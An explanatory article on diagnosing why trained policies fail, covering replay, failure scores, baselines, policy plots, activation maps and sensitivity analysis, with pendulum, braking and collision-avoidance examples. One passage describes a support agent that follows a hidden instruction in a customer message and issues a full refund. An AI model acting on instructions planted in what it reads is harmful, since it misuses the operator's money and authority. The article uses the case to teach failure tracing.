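# Diagnosing why a trained policy or model failed: policy plots, sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients and Shapley values

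## What is explained: the failure, the score and the features

Failure diagnosis for a trained policy or model means finding out which inputs, states or moments produced a failure that has already occurred. A *policy* is a rule, often a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does, such as a camera image to a steering angle or a tilt reading to a motor torque. Training sets the numbers inside the network and nobody writes the rule as code, so an engineer whose car has hit a barrier cannot look up the line that turned the wheel. The engineer can run the policy again with something changed and see what happens or, with access to the network's internals, compute how its output responds to its input.

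A *rollout* is one run of a policy in its environment or in a simulator. It produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to end. The rollout is a *failure* if the trajectory breaks the specification of the task, for example, if a car leaves the track or two aircraft come too close. An image classifier has a single input and output instead of a rollout, and its failure is a single wrong answer. Most of the tools for diagnosing policies also work on image classifiers, and several were first developed for them.

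A *feature* is one unit of input that can be blamed for the output, such as a sensor reading, a region of an image or a gust of wind at one moment. An *attribution* is a number assigned to each feature for its share in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, defines attribution narrowly as splitting one prediction into one contribution per feature. It distinguishes this from causal effect and from interpretability, meaning how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. If a method attributes 0.4 of a score to glare, one can infer that shading the camera would lower the score by 0.4 only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people who use these methods rarely state.

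A *local* explanation covers one case, such as why a particular rollout failed, while a *global* explanation covers which features drive the policy's actions across all the states it meets. Diagnosis starts with a local explanation because a failure is a single case. The repair usually has to reach further, since fixing one rollout is of little use if similar ones still fail.

### From finding a failure to diagnosing it

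Engineers mostly come to diagnosis through testing. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss due from MIT Press in November 2026, suggests where diagnosis fits among other validation methods. According to Penguin Random House's description, the book starts with formulating validation problems, then covers falsification (searching for rollouts that fail), estimating the probability of failure, reachability analysis (computing which states a system could ever enter), explainability, and monitoring systems while they run. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* follows much the same sequence and lists explainability among its topics, with applications from air traffic control and self-driving cars.

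Formal verification can find failures or prove that there are none. But it often has trouble scaling to large problems because it considers every possible execution, according to *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (2020). A failure in a large network is therefore more likely to be found in simulation, which shows that a rollout went wrong but not why. A talk at JuliaCon (2025) used such a case, in which two aircraft are on a collision course and a series of observation errors misleads the controller that is trying to keep them apart, until they collide. A search can find those errors, but it doesn't show which of them mattered or what to change in the controller.

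The question "Why did it fail?" can also have two purposes, reproducing the failure and avoiding it, which *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) treats separately. To reproduce a failure, an engineer needs to know conditions that are sufficient to cause it again. Testers can then generate more failures of the same kind, which is most useful when failures are rare. Avoiding the failure requires knowing what changes would have prevented it. Knowing one does not automatically give the other, for a reason explained below.

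### Two invented examples

Both of the following systems are invented, and small enough to think through by hand.

Example A is a learned policy that balances an inverted pendulum, a rod hinged at its lower end that topples without constant correction. At each step, the policy reads the rod's angle and angular velocity and applies a torque, while a random push disturbs the rod. A rollout lasts 40 steps, and the rod falls in the one under investigation.

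Example B is a braking system with three features, each between 0 and 1: glare on the camera (x₁), blur on its lens (x₂) and the load in the vehicle (x₃). Its failure score is

F = min(1, 2·x₁·x₂²) + 0.2·x₃

and the system fails when F is above 0.5. At (0, 0, 0), with no glare, no blur and no load, F = 0. The failing case is (1, 1, 1), where F = min(1, 2) + 0.2 = 1.2. Glare on a clean lens adds nothing to the score, because the product is zero, and blur without glare adds nothing either. Together they add up to 1, where the cap stops them. Load adds at most 0.2, whatever the other two are. With a real network nobody has such a formula; here it allows anyone to check a method's answer against the truth.

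### Replaying the failure

The engineer first has to reproduce the failure. A simulator takes its random numbers from a generator that starts from a *seed*, and the same seed gives the same numbers, so storing the seed is the simplest way to record a failure. But if someone edits the simulator so that it draws one extra random number at the start, every later draw shifts, and the pendulum receives different pushes. It is safer to store the seed, the starting state and the 40 pushes themselves. Storing the pushes also makes it easy to replace the one at step 12 while keeping the other 39 at their recorded values, which is the kind of experiment that makes up most of diagnosis.

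If a policy draws its actions at random, the record should include the random numbers behind the draws as well as the actions, so that the policy can respond to the new state after a push is changed.

Agents built on large language models, which work through a task by calling tools one step after another, are harder to replay. Like a record-and-replay debugger, the method in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) records every input that could vary and re-executes the ordinary code, treating the call to the model as the only part that can still vary. Models hosted by a provider vary between identical calls even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove randomness from their choice of words. This happens because the sum of rounded numbers depends on the order of the additions, and the computation on the server changes with the number of requests it handles together. Shah therefore reports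 how often the replayed action matched the original and does not claim exact reproduction. A local model with a fixed seed, handling a single stream of requests, did replay exactly.

When replay is inexact, a single rerun is weak evidence. If an agent fails in 30 of 100 unchanged reruns, an edit that has no effect will still appear to fix the failure about 70 times in 100. Shah's answer is to run each altered trajectory forward many times and compare the full distributions of outcomes, with confidence intervals. This takes more computation, and some effects will be too small to distinguish from noise.

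### Choosing the failure score

A rollout is a long record, but attribution methods divide up a single number. Someone has to choose that number, called the *failure score*, and the resulting attributions depend on the choice.

The simplest score is yes or no. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems in which several language-model agents work together, defines a function Z that equals 1 when the final result of a trajectory is anomalous, and the search for a culprit starts only then. Such a score is easy to agree on but coarse, as the braking system illustrates. Suppose glare and blur are each either fully on or fully off. Unless both are on, adding the load raises F from 0 to 0.2, and the system still passes. When both are on, the load raises F from 1 to 1.2, and the system fails as it did before. The load never changes the verdict, so a yes/no score gives it no blame.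 With F itself as the score, the load contributes 0.2 in all four combinations. Neither answer is wrong. An engineer who only wants to get the system below the failure threshold can ignore the load for now, but one who wants a comfortable margin has to take it into account.

A *safety margin* is a graded score that measures the distance between what happened and the limit. For the pendulum, the engineer could take the largest tilt during the run as a fraction of the tilt allowed. Weakening the push at step 12 may not save the rod. A yes/no score would then record only another failure, but the margin might show that the rod nearly stayed within the limit. Shah's outcome score also runs from 0 to 1, and the user supplies the function that computes it. Shah prefers a fixed rule to a language model judge because the judge adds noise.

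When the question is about one action rather than the whole run, the usual score is a *logit*, the raw number a network gives an option before converting these numbers into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey explain this score whenever a model chooses among several classes. The logit for "brake" can rise while braking becomes less likely, if the logit for "coast" rises faster. If the policy coasted when it should have braked, the difference between the two logits is therefore a better score to explain.

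A score can also give unrelated failures the same value. Yaacov and colleagues avoid this in their main example, in which a neural controller drives a car on a track with obstacles. Their status function returns 1 if the car finishes the task and −*i* if it crashes on or close to obstacle *i*, and the analysis then compares the status of an altered scene with that of the original. A crash into obstacle 6 therefore doesn't count as reproducing a crash into obstacle 2. However, a change that moves the crash from one obstacle to another also counts as a changed outcome, so anyone using such a score for repair should check that the new status is 1.

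### Choosing and grouping the features

An explanation can attribute a failure only to the listed features. On Yaacov and colleagues' track, each obstacle is one feature, present or absent, although two coordinates describe its position. The shape of the track is not a feature because a track must have some shape, so its shape cannot be removed. If the network handles tight bends badly and swings wide into an obstacle, the explanation will list only obstacles, and the engineer has to work out that the bend contributed.

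For the pendulum, at least two lists of features make sense. The angle and angular velocity at one step suit the question of why the policy applied the torque it did at that step. The 40 pushes suit the question of why the rod fell. Some methods depend on trying out subsets of the features, and 40 features have about 1.1 trillion subsets. Grouping the pushes into eight blocks of five reduces this to 256 but loses detail. If one push in a block did harm and another helped, their effects may cancel, and the block may seem to have played no part in the fall.

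*Explaining Models and Predictions*, a textbook chapter on statistical modelling, notes that an analyst can state an explanation in terms of either the original predictors or features derived from them. Suppose the pendulum's angular velocity is calculated from two successive angle readings. Attributing the failure to velocity accurately describes the network's input, but the underlying fault may be in the angle sensor. An explanation in terms of the original angle readings would point more directly to the part that needs repair.

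When the features are moments in time, the step that caused the failure often comes before the last conspicuous one. Shah describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issues the money only carries out a decision made one step earlier. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step that introduced the error responsible for the eventual failure. This definition works for the refund but less well for the two aircraft, where a series of observation errors misleads the controller and perhaps no single error would have done so. The standard formulation in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* also returns one agent and one time step, though the paper notes that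 it can extend to several steps when causes interact.

### Choosing what to compare with

A failure needs explaining against something that did not fail, or did not fail as badly. The *baseline* is the reference input that plays this part. Sarpong and Commey write the quantity that most additive methods divide up as

Δf = f(x) − f(x′)

where x is the input under investigation, x′ the baseline and f the model's output. For the braking system the baseline is (0, 0, 0), so there is 1.2 − 0 = 1.2 to share out among glare, blur and load. Other common baselines are an average input, draws from the training data, or a stand-in such as a blurred copy of the image, and each can change the result.

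The natural baseline for the pendulum is a run without pushes. If the rod stays up in that run, the attribution assigns the whole fall to the pushes and none of it to the policy, even though the policy is what the engineer will retrain. This happens with any attribution method, because attribution divides the difference in outcome between the two runs among the things that changed, and the policy is the same in both. The engineer can learn from the attribution which situation the policy could not handle, but still has to work out why.

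The explanation also depends on whether the comparison starts from the empty track or the failing scene. Yaacov and colleagues define a *sufficient* explanation as a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when added to the empty track. They define a *necessary* explanation as a minimal set whose removal from the failing scene changes the outcome. In their running example, the sets {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} are each sufficient for the crash. An engineer who had found only {3, 5, 6} and removed obstacle 3 would see the same crash again, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are still there. Removing 1 and 3 together does change the outcome, but those two obstacles on an otherwise empty track do not reproduce the crash.

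In the braking system, by contrast, the only minimal sufficient set is glare together with blur, and removing either one from the failing case prevents the failure, since F then drops to 0.2. When either of two causes is sufficient alone, both have to be removed. An engineer who does not know which kind of failure is present may fix only one of these causes, see the failure persist and conclude that the diagnosis was wrong.

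### An action, its outcome and the predicted outcome

Even with a baseline and a list of features, "explain what the policy did" can refer to three different numbers. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish behaviour (the choice of an action in a given state), outcomes (the measurable consequences of acting) and predictions (estimates of those consequences, made by the system itself or by an onlooker). They argue that earlier work often did not separate the three clearly, and their example of a car that follows road signs shows why this is a problem.

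At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. At the second, it points left and gives 2 miles. The car turns right, then left, and arrives. Each action subtracts 1 point and arrival adds 10, so the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also have led to the goal, by a route of the same length.

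To measure how much the sign's direction and its distance each contributed at the first junction, Beechey and colleagues compare the car that reads both with a car that reads neither. They divide the difference using Shapley values, a rule for sharing out a number among features that act together. In this version, either piece of information is enough to identify the correct turn, so the two always get equal shares.

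| What is explained at the first junction | Both features known | Neither known | Share of direction | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: return the car actually earns | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted outcome: estimate of the return | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign gets credit for the action because it made the car turn right. It gets no credit for the outcome, since both turns lead to equally long routes. Its share of the prediction is negative because an observer who knows nothing about the junction would guess the average of 8 and 9, and the sign reveals that the car is at the junction further from the goal. If the complaint was that the trip took too long, an engineer who explained the action would correctly identify why the car turned right, but that would not explain the delay.

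Of the three, predictions are the easiest to explain by accident, because many training methods produce a second network alongside the policy that estimates the return as a single number. Beechey and colleagues use a game of tic-tac-toe between an optimal player and a perfect opponent to show how this can go wrong. The player must block the bottom-centre square or lose on the next move. Explaining the outcome puts the most weight on the opponent's two marks, as one would hope, but explaining the prediction gives zero to all nine squares. Every game between these two players ends in a draw, so the estimated return is zero in every position and there is nothing to divide among the squares.

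Averaging local attributions over many cases, a common way to get a global attribution, can hide a feature whose contributions differ in sign. For the road-sign car, the sign's direction contributes +0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second, where the sign points left. The average is zero, even though the sign's direction helps determine every turn the car makes. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.25, which shows that the feature matters, but an engineer can no longer tell whether it raised or lowered the probability.

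## Plotting the policy and its rollouts

An engineer can often find the fault in a small policy by plotting it. A *policy plot*, or heat map, has one state variable on each axis and colours each point by the action the policy takes there. The pendulum policy in example A depends only on angle and angular velocity, so a single plot covers every state within the range of the axes.

### Drawing the pendulum's policy

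The engineer puts the rod's angle on the horizontal axis, from −0.5 to 0.5 radians in steps of 0.01, and its angular velocity on the vertical axis, from −2 to 2 radians per second in steps of 0.04. Positive values mean the rod is leaning or moving to the right. The engineer then computes the network's torque for all 10,201 combinations of the 101 angles and 101 velocities. This needs no simulation, because the network takes only these two numbers as input. The plot shows leftward torque in blue and rightward torque in red, with paler shades for weaker torque.

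The engineer draws each rollout over the policy plot as a line through its 40 states. A line moves right in the upper half of the plot, where the velocity is positive, and left in the lower half. A run that recovers from a push therefore curls back towards the centre, while a run in which the rod falls heads to the upper right or lower left. A sudden push appears as a vertical jump because it changes the velocity before the angle has time to change. If failed and successful runs are in different colours, the engineer can see where they diverge.

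The last layer is a scatter of dots for the states that the policy saw in training.

### Reading the plot

A sound policy pushes left when the rod leans right and is moving right. If the rod leans right but is already swinging back quickly, the policy should ease off or even push right to slow it down. The border between blue and red should therefore slope from the upper left to the lower right, through the centre. The pendulum is also symmetric, so turning the plot through 180 degrees and swapping the colours should give the same picture. A clear departure from this symmetry suggests a fault, even when the ideal torques are unknown.

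An abrupt border, with full torque in opposite directions on either side and no pale strip between, is a warning sign. Near the border, a small error in the angle reading reverses the torque, and the policy may switch back and forth at every step. Some tasks require an abrupt change, such as steering a car to one side or the other of an obstacle, so the engineer has to judge whether the border makes sense for the task.

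A red patch at the upper right is worse, because there the policy pushes a falling rod further over. The patch matters only if rollouts reach it, since the grid includes combinations of angle and velocity that may never occur. The plot can also miss a patch narrower than the grid spacing, so it is worth drawing a finer grid around the states where the failed run went wrong.

Suppose the engineer trained the policy to imitate the torques of an older controller that never let the rod lean more than 0.15 radians. The training dots form a small cloud around the centre. In the failed run, a push at step 12 moves the state outside the cloud, and at step 14 the line enters a red patch where the colour should be blue. There were no training examples in that region, so nothing in training determined the network's output there. Policies trained by imitation are prone to this failure because a good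 demonstrator rarely enters the states from which the policy most needs to recover.

However, every fall ends outside the cloud, because the training data contain no fallen rods. The engineer therefore needs to check whether the policy applied the wrong torque while the rod could still recover. The engineer can restart the simulator from the recorded state at step 14 and apply the strongest leftward torque instead. If the rod recovers, the wrong torque contributed to the fall, and it makes sense to record what the older controller would do in such states and add those states and actions to the training data. If the rod still falls, the engineer has to look at earlier steps or at the strength of the motor.

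### Slices through a larger state space

If the pendulum stood on a moving cart, the policy would also take the cart's position and velocity as inputs. With 101 values per variable, the grid would grow from 10,201 points to 101⁴, or about 104 million. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, measured an average of 0.6 milliseconds per query for one of their networks. At that speed, 10,201 queries take about 6 seconds and 104 million take about 17 hours. Batching the queries shortens this, but the plot's two axes can still show only two of the four variables.

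The usual solution is a *slice*, a plot of two variables with all the others fixed. The fixed values can hide a failure completely. For example, an engineer could plot the failure score of the braking system in example B instead of an action. With glare and load on the axes and blur fixed at 0, the score is 0.2 times the load, so it never exceeds 0.2 and glare appears harmless. But with blur fixed at 1 and no load, the system fails as soon as glare passes 0.25. No slice with blur fixed below about 0.39 contains a failure, so the system would look safe to an engineer who fixed blur at a typical value of 0.3.

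It is better to fix the other variables at their values in the failing state. But these values change during a rollout, so a line showing the rollout soon crosses colours computed for different states. Colouring the line by the actions the policy took avoids this mismatch.

### Policy plots of a collision avoidance system

A real example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists its seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system outputs one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that, in the ACAS X family, a wrong advisory can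 steer an aircraft towards the intruder.

The original system looks up the score of each advisory in a table with 120 million grid points and picks the highest. Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce this table using about a thousandth of the storage. To compare the two, they drew the aircraft at the centre of a top-down map and coloured each point by the advisory the system would issue if the intruder were there. The intruder's distance and direction vary across the map, while the other five variables stay fixed.

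Julian and colleagues moved to an array of 45 small networks for speed, but the first version had more near mid-air collisions in simulation than the table did. Plots of the score for "clear of conflict" helped explain why. The table's plot had a dark band, with scores of −15 or lower, in a region where scores were otherwise close to zero. The band came from a penalty for ending an alert while the two aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. A network represents a continuous function, so it fits such a sharp edge poorly, and trying to fit it had caused errors throughout the plot. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back by formula after the network computed its scores.

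The policy plots of the table and the networks now matched well, but the simulations still had too many *reversals*, in which the system changes the direction of a turn it has already advised. The plots had left out the adjustments the system makes to the scores before choosing an advisory, partly to avoid ending strong alerts too early. When these adjustments were included, the area of strong alerts grew much more in the table's plot than in the networks'. The training method had widened the gap between the networks' best score and the rest, so the adjustments could no longer change the choice. Julian and colleagues retrained the networks to match the table's choices after adjustment.

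| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| First array of networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| Penalty taken out of training data | 1.56 | 4.4% |
| Trained on adjusted choices | 1.45 | 3.1% |

These plots were unusually useful because the table gave a correct answer for every point, which most engineers do not have, and because the simulations had already shown that something was wrong. An engineer who relied only on the matching policy plots would have stopped investigating too early. The lesson for other systems is to plot the action that reaches the controls, after any filters or corrections to the network's output.

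### Failures outside the slice

Similar plots exist for a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. One in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) fixes both aircraft's climb rates at zero and the previous advisory at "clear of conflict". In the plots in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), the network appears to represent its table well, but the paper still calls for formal verification.

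A plot drawn at one pair of speeds can miss collisions that happen at others. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) searched backwards from collisions for starting states that lead to them, under ideal conditions with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight. They proved that a version of the system with rounded states was safe when the aircraft flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. Over the full range of speeds, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks. Many of these collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so a plot drawn at the first pair of speeds would not have shown them.

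In one case, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's direction had passed from −π to π, both of which mean straight behind the aircraft. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. A policy plot through that state should show the jump as an abrupt border running back from the tail, even though the encounter doesn't change there.

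Plotting every slice is impractical. ACAS Xu has 45 combinations of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, and using ten values each for the intruder's heading and the two speeds would bring the total to 45,000 plots. Even a complete set would show only one advisory at a time, but a collision depends on how the aircraft moves under a series of advisories.

The alternative is to plot only the states that rollouts visit. A thousand runs of the pendulum give 40,000 points, and adding state variables does not increase this number. But the plot is blank wherever no run went. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters at equal altitude, batches of 1.5 million contained an average of about 17 unsafe runs. With the vertical separation changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. A plot of visited states is therefore more useful after a search for failures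 than after random testing.

### Maps made from the network's activations

A policy that plays a video game from the screen takes thousands of pixels as input, and no two of them make useful axes for a plot. An *embedding* instead gives each state two calculated coordinates that place similar states close together. The engineer can measure similarity by comparing the network's *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce for a given input.

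In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) mapped game states for networks that had learned three Atari games. They recorded 120,000 states and, for each, the 512 activations of the last hidden layer. They compressed the 512 activations to 50 numbers, then applied t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The user can colour the map by the network's estimate of future reward, the number of lives left or the player's position, and click on a point to see the game screen.

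Failed runs that end in the same group of points on such a map may share a cause. The coordinates have no meaning on their own, so the engineer has to open the screens to find out what the group has in common. The distance between two groups is also an unreliable measure of how different they are, and changing a t-SNE setting can rearrange the map.

Standard clustering methods, which divide states into groups automatically, assume that the data points are independent, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (2016) notes that successive states of a rollout are not. Zahavy and colleagues changed the method to also consider each state's neighbours in time when assigning it to a group, so that a rollout does not switch rapidly back and forth between groups. They then drew the groups as nodes of a graph and the transitions between them as arrows.

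ARLIN, a software toolkit, follows much the same approach, and MITRE's *Explainability Tutorial* applies it to a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft between two flags. The toolkit builds a map, a set of clusters and a graph from 50,000 recorded states. For each cluster, it computes the average reward and the average *value*, the network's estimate of future return. Runs end in four of the clusters, and two of those are failures. In one, both value and reward are low, and the screenshots show hard landings. In the other, reward is low but value is higher, and the spacecraft is drifting out of bounds.

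MITRE calls a failure expected if the value estimate dropped beforehand and unexpected if it stayed high until the end. In an expected failure, the damage was probably done earlier, and the engineer can follow the arrows back to the cluster where the estimate was still high. In an unexpected failure, the estimate itself was wrong, perhaps because training included few states of that kind. Both explanations need to be checked in individual runs, since the average for a cluster can combine several kinds of failure.

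### Picking out the important moments

The engineer can also watch the runs, but a thousand of them take too long. Amir and Amir, in *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), proposed choosing a short summary automatically. Their method scores each state by its importance,

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return if the policy takes action a in state s and acts as usual afterwards. The method keeps the states with the highest scores and shows each with a few steps before and after it. A car reaching its motorway exit is the example in *I Don't Think So* (2021). Suppose leaving the motorway there has a Q of 10 and driving on has a Q of 2, because of the detour. The importance is 8. On an empty stretch where changing lanes costs almost nothing, the two values might be 10 and 9.8, and the importance is only 0.2.

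PolicyExplainer, an interactive tool that Mishra, Soni and colleagues describe in *Why?* (2022), ranks states by the highest Q minus the average Q over all actions, whereas HIGHLIGHTS subtracts the lowest Q. If four actions have Q values of 10, 10, 10 and 0, the HIGHLIGHTS score is 10 and the PolicyExplainer score is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. If the values are 10, 0, 0 and 0, the HIGHLIGHTS score is still 10, but the PolicyExplainer score rises to 7.5. PolicyExplainer's formula is therefore better for finding states in which only one action avoids a crash, because HIGHLIGHTS also gives high scores to states with only one action to avoid.

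Both depend on estimates of Q, which usually come from the same training as the policy. If the network's Q estimates are wrongly equal for braking and coasting just before a crash, that state gets a low importance score and may not appear in the summary. For diagnosis, it is therefore safer to start from the failed runs and use the importance scores to decide which of their steps to watch first.

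Summaries are also limited by the runs they are drawn from. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Counterfactual Trajectories*, even the most informative runs from training conditions may reveal little about behaviour in unfamiliar ones. The paper's method steers the policy into more varied states and shows how it behaves there. In a user study, this helped people judge policies in one of two tasks.

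### Many runs in one picture

*Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß et al., 2025) plots crashes and near-crashes from many runs on one map. The runs are from an extended version of Racetrack, a grid-world driving task, with traffic, ice, sand and broken road. A state is critical if a crash will follow within D steps unless one of the vehicles involved changes its velocity, and D = 0 is the crash itself. Each map position has a symbol made of four rings, one for each value of D from 0 in the centre to 3 on the outside, and the colour of each ring shows how many critical states occurred there.

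At a position with many near-crashes and few crashes, the policy takes risks that usually don't end in a crash. The user can select a symbol, list the states it represents and open a full run. In that run, arrows show the car's intended and actual moves, which helps to distinguish a bad decision from a slide on ice.

Gros and colleagues tested the tool with 68 students. Half had the full tool and half had only the plotted runs, without the overview, the velocities or the marking of critical states. The full-tool group did better on most questions that asked them to classify given situations, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When asked to find situations of each kind themselves, the full-tool group gave about 15% more correct answers and explained more of them accurately, and both differences were significant at the 99% level. Some advantage is unsurprising, since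 the tool marks critical states and most of the situations to be found were critical. The study supports using such a map to find failures worth examining, but doesn't show whether it helps anyone repair them.

For tasks that have no positions to plot on a map, *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) summarises runs as a graph. Each node is a cluster of similar states, and each arrow is an action labelled with its probability. Each node also shows the estimated future reward and the estimated risk of breaking a safety rule, both averaged over the states in the cluster. If one state in a cluster of 50 has a risk of 1 and the others have none, the node shows 0.02, so an engineer should check the highest risk in a cluster as well as the average.

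PolicyExplainer combines several of these views. Its overview shows each state as a circle coloured by the chosen action and placed near states with similar features. The user can ask why the policy took an action, why it did not take another, or when it takes a given action. To answer, the tool trains a *decision tree* (a series of yes/no tests on the features) to copy the policy, then shows the tests that lead to the action. For a "why not" question, it finds the nearest state in which the policy would take the other action and shows the tests for both states.

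Mishra and colleagues compared these visual answers with text explanations in a study of ten graduate students. The students rated the visual answers as easier to understand, more trustworthy and less tiring, and spent an average of 40 seconds on a "why" question, compared with 98 seconds with text. The times for "when" questions were almost equal, although the figures for text leave out trials that students gave up on. Three HIV researchers who tried the tool on a drug treatment policy also found it easy to use. These results are evidence that people can read the display, but little evidence that it helps with diagnosis, because ratings and reading times do not measure whether someone has found a fault. The three test problems had between 500 and 10,368 states, few enough for the tree to match the policy in at least 99% of them. The tool does not yet handle images.

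### Which feature drove the action

An engineer can read along a row of the pendulum's full policy plot to see how the torque depends on the angle at a fixed velocity. A plot of visited states does not allow this, because the angle and velocity increase together as the rod falls to the right. The recorded states therefore do not show which of the two the policy responded to. The Racetrack map has the same limit. If ten crashes at one junction involve both oncoming traffic and a nearby wall, the rings do not show which the network reacted to, or failed to react to.

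PolicyExplainer's answers name the features that the decision tree uses, which may not be the ones the network relies on. Suppose that in the rollouts, the brake lights of the car in front come on whenever the gap to it closes. A tree that tests the lights and a tree that tests the gap would both reproduce every recorded action, and the network might rely on either. To find out which, the engineer has to put the policy in a state absent from the rollouts, with the lights on and the gap wide, and see whether it brakes.

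## Changing one feature at a time, and what it costs

Switching on the brake lights while the gap stays wide is an example of *one-at-a-time analysis*. The engineer changes a single feature, keeps the others fixed and records the change in the output. This works on any system the engineer can rerun, even without access to the network's internals.

### The procedure

The engineer starts from a reference case, usually the recorded failure, and records its failure score. The engineer then picks several values for one feature, reruns the system at each one with everything else as recorded, and records the scores. That feature is then restored to its recorded value, and the engineer repeats the process for the next one. A feature's effect is the spread between its highest and lowest scores, or the change in the score if only one new value was tried.

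Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, give a common version that uses only the two ends of the range:

(yᵢᵐᵃˣ − yᵢᵐⁱⁿ) / (xᵢᵐᵃˣ − xᵢᵐⁱⁿ)

Here yᵢᵐᵃˣ is the output with feature i at its maximum and the other features at their usual values, and yᵢᵐⁱⁿ is the output with feature i at its minimum instead. Dividing by the width of the range gives the change per unit, so the result depends on the units. For features in different units, such as degrees and kilograms, comparing the undivided changes is usually more informative.

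Testing a feature at only two values can miss a threshold between them. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that plotting the output over the full range reveals thresholds and curves, and the braking system in example B has both. In the failing case (1, 1, 1), reducing blur makes no difference until it reaches about 0.71, because the cap holds the score at 1.2. The score then drops, and the system passes once blur is below about 0.39. Reducing glare makes no difference until it reaches 0.5, and the system passes only once glare falls to 0.15. An engineer who tried only a 20% reduction in each would conclude that neither feature mattered.

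The range should cover values the system could actually meet, such as the middle 95% of those recorded in operation. A range that is too narrow hides effects, as the 20% reduction does, and one that is too wide makes a feature look more important than it is in use. Some features also can't change on their own in the real system. If the pendulum's velocity is calculated from successive angle readings, changing only the velocity gives the network a combination of inputs that no real rod would produce, and the network's response may have little to do with the failure.

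In a system with randomness, such as sensor noise, the engineer compares averages over several runs of the original and the altered version. It helps to use the same random numbers for both versions, so that a lucky or unlucky draw affects both and mostly cancels in the difference. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference (its typical random error) is

σ · √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

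where σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs and ρ is the correlation between paired runs. Suppose the pendulum's largest tilt, as a fraction of the limit, has a standard deviation of 0.10. With 20 independent runs of each version, the standard error is about 0.032. If shared random numbers give a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.010, which would otherwise take 200 runs of each. The benefit shrinks in long rollouts when a small change early on sends the two versions down different paths.

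Testing many features also produces false alarms. If an engineer makes 80 changes that have no effect and accepts any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, about four of the changes will appear to matter. Repeating the tests that showed the largest effects, with new random numbers, can help identify these false alarms.

### The braking system, starting from either end

One-at-a-time analysis can start from the baseline and switch features on, or start from the failing case and reset them. For the braking system, the two approaches give very different answers.

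| Feature | Added to the baseline (0, 0, 0) | Reset in the failing case (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Glare (x₁) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Blur (x₂) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Load (x₃) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Difference to explain | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Changing one feature at a time from the baseline misses almost all of the failure, because neither glare nor blur has any effect alone. If we start from the failing case instead, removing either one takes away the whole 1.0 that they produce together, so that 1.0 is counted twice.

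Both errors come from the interaction between glare and blur, the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects:

φ₁₂ = F(1, 1, 0) − F(1, 0, 0) − F(0, 1, 0) + F(0, 0, 0) = 1.0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.0

Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, write any change in a model's output as the sum of such terms: one for each feature alone, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on. In the braking system only two terms are nonzero, load alone (0.2) and glare with blur (1.0), and they add up to 1.2. Adding a feature to the baseline gives its *main effect*, which leaves out all interactions. Resetting it in the failing case gives its *total effect*, which includes every interaction involving it. The total effects of glare and blur therefore each include the full 1.0, while their main effects leave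 it out. Dividing it between them requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value.

The total effect is the more useful number for some repairs because it correctly gives the drop in score, 1.0, from removing the glare alone or the blur alone. But an engineer who read the two figures as shares of the score would expect removing both to lower it by 2.0, which is more than the entire score.

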